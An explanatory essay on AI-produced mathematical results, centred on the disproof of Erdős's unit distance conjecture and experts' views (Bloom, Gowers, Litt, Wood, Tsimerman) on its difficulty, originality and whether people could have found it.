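Bloom asks of any AI-generated proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. In this case he also asks whether we now understand discrete geometry better, and answers with "a moderated yes". In his view, number-theoretic constructions have much more to contribute to such questions than people suspected, and the number theory involved can be very deep. He expected many algebraic number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry in the following months. Bloom was soon one of four mathematicians who used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture.

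He qualifies his yes because the disproof brings no powerful new geometric tools or unsuspected structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He thinks some people in the area will be a little disappointed. Sawin could raise the lower bound on the exponent by refining the construction, but the method offers no way to lower the upper bound, and doing so probably requires new geometric ideas.

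Bloom's test is demanding because it gives little credit for learning that the conjecture is false. That knowledge is valuable, since nobody needs to spend another decade trying to prove the conjecture. But the test is fair to the AI, because the result depends on what the proof teaches geometers, regardless of who or what found it.

Bloom also insists that readers not overlook the human contribution. He says the AI's original proof was "completely valid", and that researchers at OpenAI and the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper then "significantly improved" it. He concludes that people still play a vital role in discussing, digesting and improving such a proof and exploring its consequences.

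The AI's original proof was valid, so the nine authors' work made the argument easier to understand and build on but was not needed to prove the theorem. They reduced many split primes to one and replaced the AI's towers, whose degrees are powers of 3, with towers whose degrees are powers of 2, which are slightly simpler to write down. Their only clue to why the model had used powers of 3 was a line in its working about "nuisances" with powers of 2. They noticed that the theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna makes the AI's careful balancing of primes against relations unnecessary. They also traced the pigeonhole step to an idea that Jordan Ellenberg, Akshay Venkatesh and others had used in number theory.

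People were vital to understanding the result in May, but not to establishing it. Even in that work, ChatGPT helped the nine authors find a convenient reference for a bound on the class number. The episode is evidence that experts improved an AI proof, but it leaves open whether a later model could do the same.

A later case separates the two roles more clearly. Erdős's problem number 1, which he posed in 1931 at age 18, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also form one, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily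 small fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

A computer had checked every step in Lean, so the proof didn't need human confirmation. Bloom still worked through it, recast its matrices in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and posted a detailed sketch. He and Adamczewski write that people have not yet properly "digested" this and the model's other proofs, and that Bloom's expositions are placeholders until experts write fuller papers. People can't learn from even a correct proof if nobody reads it, and Bloom told Quanta Magazine about AI-generated papers, 100 to 200 pages long with proofs also checked by AI, that "no human is going to read".

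### The forecast and the rest of the list

Bloom ended his comment by writing that the frontiers of knowledge are "very spiky" and that the coming months and years would no doubt bring similar successes in many other areas of mathematics. He expected AI to settle long-standing problems by revealing unexpected connections and pushing existing machinery to its limit.

The first part came true quickly. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results. One settled Erdős problem 183, which concerns how many points are needed to force a triangle of a single colour when every line between two points is given one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough. The model showed that the number needed grows faster than exponentially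 in k, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Bloom groups this result with the unit distance disproof and the solution of problem 146, which concerns how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph. All three problems were famous in their fields, and he calls their solution by AI "a watershed moment".

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October. It covers 372 problems from most broad areas of mathematics, and the model fully solved 63 percent of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, so Bloom's reason in May for giving a counterexample less credit would not apply to most of them. But the 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, which fits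 his description of a spiky frontier.

His prediction about method has held less consistently. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture of Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi about graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that any finite part can be coloured with two colours after deleting very few edges. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however few the deletions. The model showed that three colours are enough if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough. Its proof removes short odd cycles in stages and then glues colourings together. The argument is elementary and does not depend on a distant branch of mathematics.

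The most complete count of later solutions covers a longer list of problems than the April list of ten. Bloom had criticised the use of his whole site as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In August he selected the 68 open conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting, requiring that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Further attempts brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The benchmark reports failures as well as solutions, unlike OpenAI's May announcement.

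By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release, though the count also includes any found by people. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

If the other nine entries on the April list had been solved at the same rate, about two would have solutions by now, close to the "at least a couple" on which Bloom had expected eventual progress. This is an extrapolation, and his ten favourites may be harder than the average of the 68. Also, any entry solved between April and August would not be among the 68.

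## Timothy Gowers on counterexamples, proofs and how to measure difficulty

Bloom was slightly less surprised once he learnt that the model had found a counterexample. Timothy Gowers felt relieved at the same news. He had misunderstood Sébastien Bubeck on a video call and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He recalls in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that he spent that evening revising his picture of the world, because a model capable of such a proof might mean that it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He realised that the model had disproved the conjecture only when he read an email the next morning.

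When OpenAI announced the result, Gowers wrote publicly that AI had solved a major open problem that many mathematicians had tried. His message, which Marginal Revolution's *The AIs are “One of Us”* (2026) reprints, doesn't mention the mistake or the relief.

Gowers thought his relief that the AI had found a counterexample rather than a proof needed explaining, because either way an AI had for the first time solved an open problem famous in his circles, with no human help beyond training the model and giving it the problem. He could easily imagine a model finding a counterexample while it still lacked some essential mathematical ability, since a computer might try lots of things and get lucky, without "deep insight". A proof seemed to need a major new idea, because the tools that Guth and Katz had introduced for distinct distances had solved many other problems but not this one. Gowers added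 that he was not claiming the model had got lucky, only that he could imagine it.

### What he had seen the models do

Gowers had already raised his opinion of the models that month. On 8 May, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described how the model had produced "PhD-level research in an hour or so" with no serious mathematical input from him.

Gowers had given the model questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of all sums of two members, including each member added to itself. The set {1, 2, 3} has five such sums, from 2 to 6, and {1, 2, 4} has six. A set of k numbers has between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 different sums, and every size in that range occurs. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough to produce every size, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do. After 17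 minutes the model had an argument that needs only numbers up to a constant times k², the best possible rate of growth. Nathanson's argument in effect uses the powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different. The model replaced these with a known set that has the same property and much smaller members.

Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. For this problem, Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proved a bound that grows exponentially with k. The model improved this to a polynomial bound in just under two hours, including the write-up. Rajagopal's sets contain progressions such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where four copies of one number add up to the next. His argument relies on such coincidences, but the progressions grow exponentially. The model started with much smaller numbers that had no such coincidences among them, then added four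 times each number to the set. This gives about half as many coincidences as the progression has. Rajagopal thought that the idea was, as far as he could tell, completely original, and that he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two.

Gowers judged the result worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", because it leant heavily on Rajagopal's work. In his other collaborations with language models, they had made useful contributions but had no "game-changing ideas". A proof of the unit distance conjecture would have required such an idea. On the evening of his mistake, he therefore believed that AI had gone from producing a thesis chapter to producing a major breakthrough in less than two weeks.

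In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Haggstrom saw the May experiment as very close to an AI writing a passable dissertation on its own. He had suggested in 2023 that this might happen within a couple of years. The comparison is generous, since one chapter built on a student's recent paper is some way from a dissertation.

### How far a counterexample differs from a proof

According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample needs only a single object "and permission to keep guessing until you have it". Some claims can be disproved this way. For example, the number 9 disproves the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime.

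No single set of points could disprove the unit distance conjecture, because it concerns only what happens as the number of points grows. A disproof needs an infinite family of sets and an argument that covers every one of them, so the model's counterexample contains a theorem. Trying out sets of points on a computer could not have settled the question, so if the model got lucky, it was in its choice of ideas.

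Gowers returned to the distinction on 12 August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers 2026), which shows that a statement's logical form does not determine whether it counts as a theorem or a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number n greater than N is a sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 that there is a constant c > 0 such that, in every dimension n, there are two norms at distance at least cn from each other. (The distance between two norms is the factor by which they still differ after a linear map has matched them as closely as possible. A theorem of Fritz John implies that it is never more than n.) Both results have the form "there is a number such that, for every relevant n, certain objects exist", yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example or counterexample.

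Gowers explains this by the role of n. Vinogradov's whole difficulty was making three primes add up to exactly n. In Gluskin's result, n is only the dimension, and the difficulty is finding two norms that are far apart.

By this test the May disproof is a counterexample, because n is only the number of points and the difficulty lies in arranging them. But Gluskin's result also weakens the reason for Gowers's relief, because it shows that a counterexample can require a major new idea. Gluskin constructed his norms by choosing their unit balls at random, which Gowers calls a "beautiful and highly influential idea". So the fact that the model had found a counterexample did not show that it had done so without a major new idea.

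### Difficulty as the length of a hint

In May Gowers also proposed a more direct way to assess how hard a result is, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". He runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, and the idea came up in discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. Gowers replaces the computer with experts and the program with a sequence of hints. The difficulty of a proof is then the number of bits in the shortest hint sequence that would let experts reconstruct it. The hints can leave out anything the experts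 already know, so a proof can be hundreds of pages long and still be easy in this sense if most of it is routine.

Length alone is not enough, because an expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible sequences of that length. Gowers therefore suggests something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Longer hints make t smaller and 2^k larger, so the difficulty is the lowest total that any hint sequence achieves. The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

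| Length of hint (k) | 2^k | Time to reconstruct (t) | 2^k + t | 2^k × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 100 | 1,124 | 102,400 |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 10 | 16,394 | 163,840 |

The ten-bit hint gives the lowest total time. Without a hint, the expert needs 10,000 units, and ten bits reduce the total to 1,124. Four more bits make the reconstruction ten times faster, but they multiply the number of possible hints by 16, so the total rises to 16,394.

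Gowers only briefly mentions a correction for the time it takes to explore the possible hints, but the last column shows how much depends on it. Adding 2^k assumes that an expert can dismiss each wrong hint in one unit of time. If a wrong hint took as long to test as the right one, the total time would be 2^k × t, and in this example it would be fastest to work without hints. A hint of k bits would then be worth having only if it made the reconstruction more than 2^k times faster. Real cases lie in between, depending on how soon an expert can tell that an idea won't work.

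Gowers also corrects for surprise. Some simple proofs take a long time to find because their ideas seem to have "no right to work" or come from a distant area, so a short hint can count for more than its length. He gives no formula for this, but information theory has a standard one, which measures a message as log₂(1/p) bits if the recipient had given it probability p. A hint that seemed 50% likely counts as one bit, and a hint that seemed 2% likely counts as about 5.6.

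### Three hints for the disproof

Gowers imagines the hints as parts of an exam question that reduce the proof to a series of exercises. To measure the hints' length, he supposes that the experts have a "hint book" in which strings of bits stand for pieces of general advice, with the shortest strings standing for the advice that is most often useful.

Gowers's first hint is "Look for a counterexample". The hint book might use 0 for this and 1 for "look for a proof", so the hint would take only one bit. But Gowers had never considered a disproof, so for him it would have been worth more than one bit. OpenAI supplied part of this hint by asking for either a proof or a disproof in its prompt.

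The next hint is "Take the best known construction and generalize it", which is such common advice that its code would be very short. Generalizing Erdős's grid of Gaussian integers means moving to another number field, and Gowers thinks this leads quite quickly to the kind of field in the AI proof. But an expert with only these two hints could easily have made Sawin's calculation, which gives Erdős's bound again for any fixed field, and given up.

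Gowers did not know enough number theory to go further, so he asked Sawin what hint would have helped. Sawin suggested trying a sequence of number fields of increasing degree while using only prime ideals of bounded norm. The norm of an ideal measures its size, and when a prime number splits completely, each of its factors has that prime as its norm. The suggestion is therefore to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small, which is close to the idea the companion paper credits to the AI. Sawin thought that even with this hint, the rest of the proof would probably have been more than an exercise.

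Gowers says that Sawin's hint, which looks long and specific, could be compressed because number fields are already under discussion by this stage. Its first half could be the general advice to replace the goal with "a non-uniform version", in which the field may change as the number of points grows. Many of the other ideas were already in the literature, so experts would either know them or need only a hint to look them up. Gowers's impression is that the total is "fairly short", even allowing for surprise and some further hints.

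Gowers guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a hint sequence "quite a bit longer", because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. That would partly justify his relief, since AI might have an advantage in certain kinds of problem rather than be about to overtake mathematicians in general. It has an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics, which helps it find unexpected connections, and it is free to spend time on statements that are probably false. On this view, it would succeed as long as the proof was not too complex.

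Gowers says that he is "speculating wildly", and the comparison is weak. He does not compute a length for either proof, and nobody has written the hint book. In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, because changing it alters the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits. But hint sequences might be only a few dozen bits long, and their length k is the exponent in 2^k. If the same proof takes ten more bits with one hint book than with another, 2^k is 1,024 times larger. The hint "use a class field tower" might well have a short code in a number theorist's book and be missing from a combinatorialist's.

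The choice of experts matters for the same reason. Someone who knew both discrete geometry and class field theory would need much less help than Gowers, but there were very few such people. Measuring difficulty against an ideal expert who has read everything leaves out much of why nobody had found this proof.

Hindsight is a further problem, as Jacob Tsimerman also warns in the companion paper. Gowers and Sawin chose their hints after seeing the proof. Before May, "generalize it" was one of many reasonable pieces of advice, and most of the others would not have helped. The term 2^k is meant to account for these alternatives, but it can do so only if someone writes the hint book before knowing which hints will work.

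The idea could still be tested on machines by giving a model increasingly long hints for a theorem whose proof it has not seen, and recording the hint length at which it first succeeds. That length would measure the theorem's difficulty for that model, which may be quite different from its difficulty for people. Xiao Ma's success with GPT-5.5 and a small hint came close to such a test.

### The Annals and the bet

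Gowers thought highly of the result even if its hint sequence was short. He said that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, probably the field's most prestigious journal, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI proof had come close to that. A quick opinion mainly concerns whether a result is important enough for the journal, and a leading combinatorialist can judge that without being able to check the number theory. A proof can also be both important and fairly easy to reconstruct, because its importance comes from the problem it settles.

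He then asked whether AI would still be limited to proofs with short hint sequences in two years. He could see this happening only if AI explored "hint space" much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious signs of that in the model's working. He bet that progress was "not about to reach a plateau", assuming that costs would keep falling so that a much smaller model could do next year what a large one did this year. He expected AI to solve many problems soon that mathematicians would "find hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". In a footnote he guessed that AI would also soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

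The first test was OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in early August. In his post of 12 August, Gowers called all ten results extraordinarily impressive. One of them settled the problem about triangles of a single colour, which he had once worked on and had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

Gowers still noticed that nearly all of AI's most famous successes were examples or counterexamples. He uses "counterexample" for an object that refutes a claim people had good reason to believe, as the unit distance disproof did. The first non-sofic group, another of the ten results, fits this definition less well. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it, and Gowers doubted that many experts strongly believed all groups were sofic. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least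 Not Yet* (2026) similarly sorted AI's results that month into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

Gowers suspected that the models were good at finding examples because they knew a great deal and tried many ideas until one worked. This would explain why experts were often amazed by an AI solution, then decided that a suitable person could have found it quite easily with "the right small hint". Models working this way would do well at testing standard examples or choosing objects at random, but less well at problems that require judging partway through whether an approach is making progress.

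He calls this judgement a "nose". By his earlier measure, someone with a good nose keeps the work near 2^k + t by dismissing bad hints quickly, while without one the work approaches 2^k × t. His doubts came from discussing open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. It often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but no longer did after five reductions without obvious progress. He thought models might be slow to learn this skill because published proofs leave out the dead ends, and a system capable of a huge search has less reason to prune it.

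In May he had seen no clear sign of inefficient search, so his view had shifted somewhat. The new evidence was limited because he was using a publicly available model, while an unreleased one had produced the ten results. He also thought models would likely overcome the problem, probably quite soon. The Next Web complains that The Decoder presented him as saying that language models are strong calculators but poor creative thinkers, which is much harsher than anything in the post.

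Gowers would be confident that a language model had cleared the hurdle if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as a 2016 result on cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, that contains no three points in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). For decades the best upper bounds on the size of a cap set were only slightly below 3^n, the number of points in the whole grid. The 2016 proof used a short argument with polynomials to lower the bound to about 2.756^n. The method was completely different from anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a flurry of work followed as people learnt what else it could be used for.

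### The bet after October

Gowers argued in August that models could not yet be better than people at everything, because their speed would then have produced "much more of a flood of results". That flood came eight weeks later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers, according to Leech and colleagues, so progress had clearly not plateaued. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

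The release also changed the balance between proofs and counterexamples, since only about a fifth of its results are counterexamples. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a counterexample in dimension nine to Borsuk's conjecture, which concerns cutting a shape into smaller pieces. It also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately.

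The figure of one fifth depends on how one classifies borderline cases. One paper in the catalogue shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. This is a statement about every possible colouring, so it counts as a theorem. But by an older result of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős, it is equivalent to the existence of a finite set of points that needs at least six colours. Gowers had made the same point in August, noting that many theorems can be turned into statements that something exists. Even if one generously reclassified such theorems as examples, it would be hard to describe most of the release as a collection of lucky examples.

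His assumption about costs also held up. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000.

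The low cost does not show that the models have learned to recognize which approaches are promising. The same estimate puts each result at between one million and 20 million tokens, or pieces of words. That is far more text than most people would write while working on a problem, and it leaves room for many dead ends. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how efficient most of the searches were.

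It is harder to settle whether mathematicians could explain the results away. The most striking result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the primes are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, nobody could prove that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. The model proved that none is above 7/8, which implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

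In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

Neither reaction settles whether the ideas were new. Leech and colleagues report a suggestion that the proof contains "nothing much" original. They note that it does prove a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The result also took more than the single agent and single prompt used for most of the release.

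Roman Sauer's reaction shows that a solution can use familiar ideas and still be impressive. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks like ordinary space close up) with an object from ergodic theory. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, to Sauer, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Although the hint arguably came from his own work, he knew the trick better than anyone, so he was well placed to judge how creatively it was used. Gowers had pointed out in May that much good human mathematics also consists of using a known idea where nobody expected it.

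People volunteered these reactions within three days of the release, so they are better evidence of astonishment than of originality. A stronger test of originality is whether the usual explanations for the unit distance disproof would also explain the later results. Those explanations are that mathematicians had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, which was false, and that few of them knew the number theory they needed.

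Neither explanation works for the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It says that when waves focus, they can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment the concentration is much weaker. Specialists believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it with the most advanced tools in their field. Guth, who co-wrote the proof that Gowers had used as his yardstick, proved the two-dimensional case with Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang in 2019.

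On 18 October OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, and a version checked in Lean followed the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture only in 2025.

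This is the kind of result that Gowers had been relieved not to see in May. It is a proof, it depends on a new device, and it settles a problem that experts had been trying to resolve in the correct direction. It also meets part of his cap-set test, because it goes far beyond what anyone had proved before. The test also requires the method to surprise Gowers and to be useful elsewhere, and a few weeks is too soon to judge its usefulness.

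The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved the following month. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of it, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The length of the code doesn't measure difficulty in Gowers's sense, since a long proof may be mostly routine. But Bernhard Riemann had looked for a proof in 1859 and given up after "some fleeting vain attempts", and generations of number theorists had tried since, so nobody can attribute the result to people having overlooked the problem or tried to prove the wrong thing.

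## Daniel Litt, Melanie Matchett Wood and Jacob Tsimerman on whether people could have found it

In May, several of the nine outside readers thought that people had overlooked the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but they differed on how close anyone had come to finding it.

Daniel Litt knew the number theory but had seen the problem only on Bloom's website. After checking the proof, he spent much of the next weekend thinking about variants and improvements. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, he calls the solution "quite clever and natural" and the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting "in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator", since earlier results had interested him mainly for what they suggested about future models. He apparently would have wanted to know about this result no matter who proved it. He leaves it to people who know geometry better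 to judge the result's importance for that field.

Some press reports quote Litt using the word "interesting", but the word in the comment he signed is "exciting". Lee (2026), in *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians*, quotes him as finding the result "interesting in itself". Lee may have had in mind a remark that Scientific American had quoted on 21 May, in which Litt called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", or another of his statements. The magazine's version is more critical of earlier AI mathematics than the signed comment, because "unique" implies that no other autonomous result was interesting at all.

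In March 2025, Litt started a social media thread against overblown predictions about AI, which led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* reports that in a podcast interview in May 2026, he described the disproof as potentially good enough for a top journal. He has since conceded the bet, according to Be Giant's August 2026 profile, *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

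### Short proofs of well-known problems

Litt compares the disproof with two earlier cases in which a fairly short, clever argument settled a well-known problem. One is Zeev Dvir's 2008 proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. This version of the Kakeya problem replaces the real numbers with a finite system of q numbers, such as the remainders on division by a prime q. A space with n coordinates then has q^n points, and each line has q points. The conjecture says that a set containing a line in every direction must include at least a fixed fraction of all the points, where the fraction depends only on n.

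Dvir supposed that such a set had fewer than q^n/n! points. A polynomial in n variables of degree less than q has more coefficients than that, so one can choose them, not all zero, to make the polynomial vanish on the set. On each line in the set, the polynomial becomes a polynomial in one variable with q zeros and degree less than q, so all the coefficients of that one-variable polynomial are zero. Its leading coefficient is the value of the original polynomial's highest-degree part at the line's direction. The highest-degree part therefore vanishes in every direction, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree less than q.

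The other case is the sensitivity conjecture, a question about measures of the complexity of yes-or-no functions, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. Earlier work had reduced it to a question about the n-dimensional cube. Huang showed that if more than half the corners are chosen, at least one of them has √n or more chosen neighbours. In an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five. Huang put a plus or minus sign on each edge so that the resulting matrix's only eigenvalues are √n and −√n, each occurring equally often. By a standard theorem, the part of the matrix belonging to the chosen corners has an eigenvalue of at least √n, which requires a corner with at least that many chosen neighbours.

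Litt gives two possible explanations for why such problems stay open. The people working on a problem may have settled on a poor approach or a wrong belief, as they did with Erdős's conjecture. Or the solution may need ideas from areas that most of them don't know. He finds both uncomfortable, because they suggest that the incentives to specialise have "cost us some high-quality science".

His own examples fit these explanations unevenly. The finite field Kakeya problem is a fair example of specialisation, because Dvir was a computer scientist and coding theorists already used polynomials in a similar way. But the sensitivity conjecture was true, and combinatorialists use eigenvalues all the time. They had lacked one good choice of signs. Some problems may stay open just because nobody happens to try the right thing, unless every unsuccessful attempt counts as a poor approach.

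Dvir's proof also shows that a short argument can have large consequences. Larry Guth and Nets Katz built on his use of polynomials in their work on distinct distances, the proof that Gowers used as his standard for deep ideas. So the shortness of the unit distance disproof is weak evidence about how much later work will build on it.

Litt did not expect missed problems to be equally common in every area of mathematics. So few people work in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, that arguably every problem there gets too little attention. But he thinks that well-known problems there are rarely solved by a clever argument and more often require new theory, and many of his colleagues work on long programmes instead of single problems. AI had made little difference to the area by May, but he did not expect that to last.

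Litt also contrasts how people and AI systems choose problems. A mathematician follows personal curiosity and tries to understand a few questions deeply. The best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. He calls this "a vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems".

Two Google DeepMind projects give an idea of how often AI solves open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, one team went through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. In January it reported solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or about one in 40, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A mathematician who spent a month on each of the 353 would need 29 years, and could not know beforehand which nine to choose.

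Going through lists also produces wrong answers. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that the disproof does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been mistaken. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this. Litt hoped the lists might at least help people focus their own attention and curiosity. But Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

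### The same experts a month earlier

Wood thinks people could have found the counterexample quickly. She imagines a group with the nine authors' expertise coming together a month before the announcement to look for one. She believes they would have succeeded in about the time the nine spent reading and thinking about the model's solution. But without that solution, nobody would have had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or to assemble these experts, and the experts might not have agreed to work on it.

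Will Sawin recalls in Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* that OpenAI's email reached him on a Friday night or Saturday morning and that he thought about it all weekend. The companion paper came out on 20 May, about two weeks after the model's successful run. Wood is therefore claiming that a group of busy people could have settled an 80-year-old question in less than two weeks.

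The nine mathematicians' work on the proof gives Wood some support. Within days they had a simpler version that uses one split prime, and Sawin had reworked almost every step to get an explicit exponent. The number theory evidently gave them little trouble once they had the main idea. Understanding AI reported that Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, which also suggests that the rest of the proof is manageable. This supports Wood if the hint was to look for a counterexample, but much less if it was to let the degree grow, since her experts would have had to find that idea themselves.

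Reading a proof is much easier than searching for one, though, because a reader knows which approach to follow. The nine spent most of their time on an argument they had good reason to think was correct. If they had spent the same hours searching for a proof, they could easily have spent them on fields that didn't help.

Wood's imaginary group would also have more help than it first appears. Its members would know that they were looking for a counterexample, which is the first of Gowers's three hints. They could also make a good guess at which tools to try, because six of the nine authors would be there for their number theory, even though the problem is in plane geometry.

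The other half of Wood's argument, that nobody would have brought these people together, is easier to accept. On this view, the difficulty lies in how mathematicians organise their work, and an AI system that has read about both fields doesn't need anyone to arrange a meeting. Wood hopes AI can help people find more applications of one field to another.

She also told Scientific American that people should perhaps spend more time "playing devil's advocate". Some of that time would go to trying to refute true conjectures, since many widely believed ones are true. Bloom's four conditions for finding the construction also suggest that a devil's advocate from combinatorics would have lacked the number theory, though one mathematician who knew it had already tried to refute the conjecture.

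### Tsimerman's attempt

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample at the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev, but made no progress. He used number fields and let the field vary, as the model later did, but he kept the degree bounded. In a field of bounded degree, a prime can break into only a limited number of factors, so getting more unit steps requires more primes or higher powers of the same ones. Both make the point sets larger, much as in Erdős's grid.

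He did think of letting the degree grow, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. The finished proof shows why it might scare an expert. The gains and losses both grow exponentially with the degree, and if the class number grows even slightly too fast, the gain disappears. Someone starting out can't know whether the gains will outweigh the losses.

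Tsimerman lists some of the choices someone would have faced: how large to make the primes and the region of points, whether to multiply many primes together, and how completely the primes must split, given that stronger demands make suitable fields harder to find. A poor choice on any one of these can hide that good ones exist. He says that little in the final solution is surprising, but warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious, and that the construction is intimidating to carry out even for someone who knows what is going on.

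His account corrects a remark that Sawin made to Gizmodo. Sawin said that people had already considered number fields, but that only the AI realised the degree could grow. At least one person had thought of letting the degree grow but decided against pursuing it, and people had not realised that it works.

Tsimerman would have belonged to Wood's group. He could have suggested the growing degree on the first day, and Litt could have told him that the towers he needed exist. Nine people sharing the calculations might have kept going where one person had stopped. But if Tsimerman, who received the Fields Medal in July, had told his colleagues that the approach usually fails, they would presumably have taken him seriously. The group might have found the counterexample, but the evidence doesn't justify Wood's certainty that it would have.

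Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an edge because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Scientific American quotes him stating this as fact. In the companion paper he says only that the episode "may indicate" such an edge, and adds that it is "not yet robustly true".

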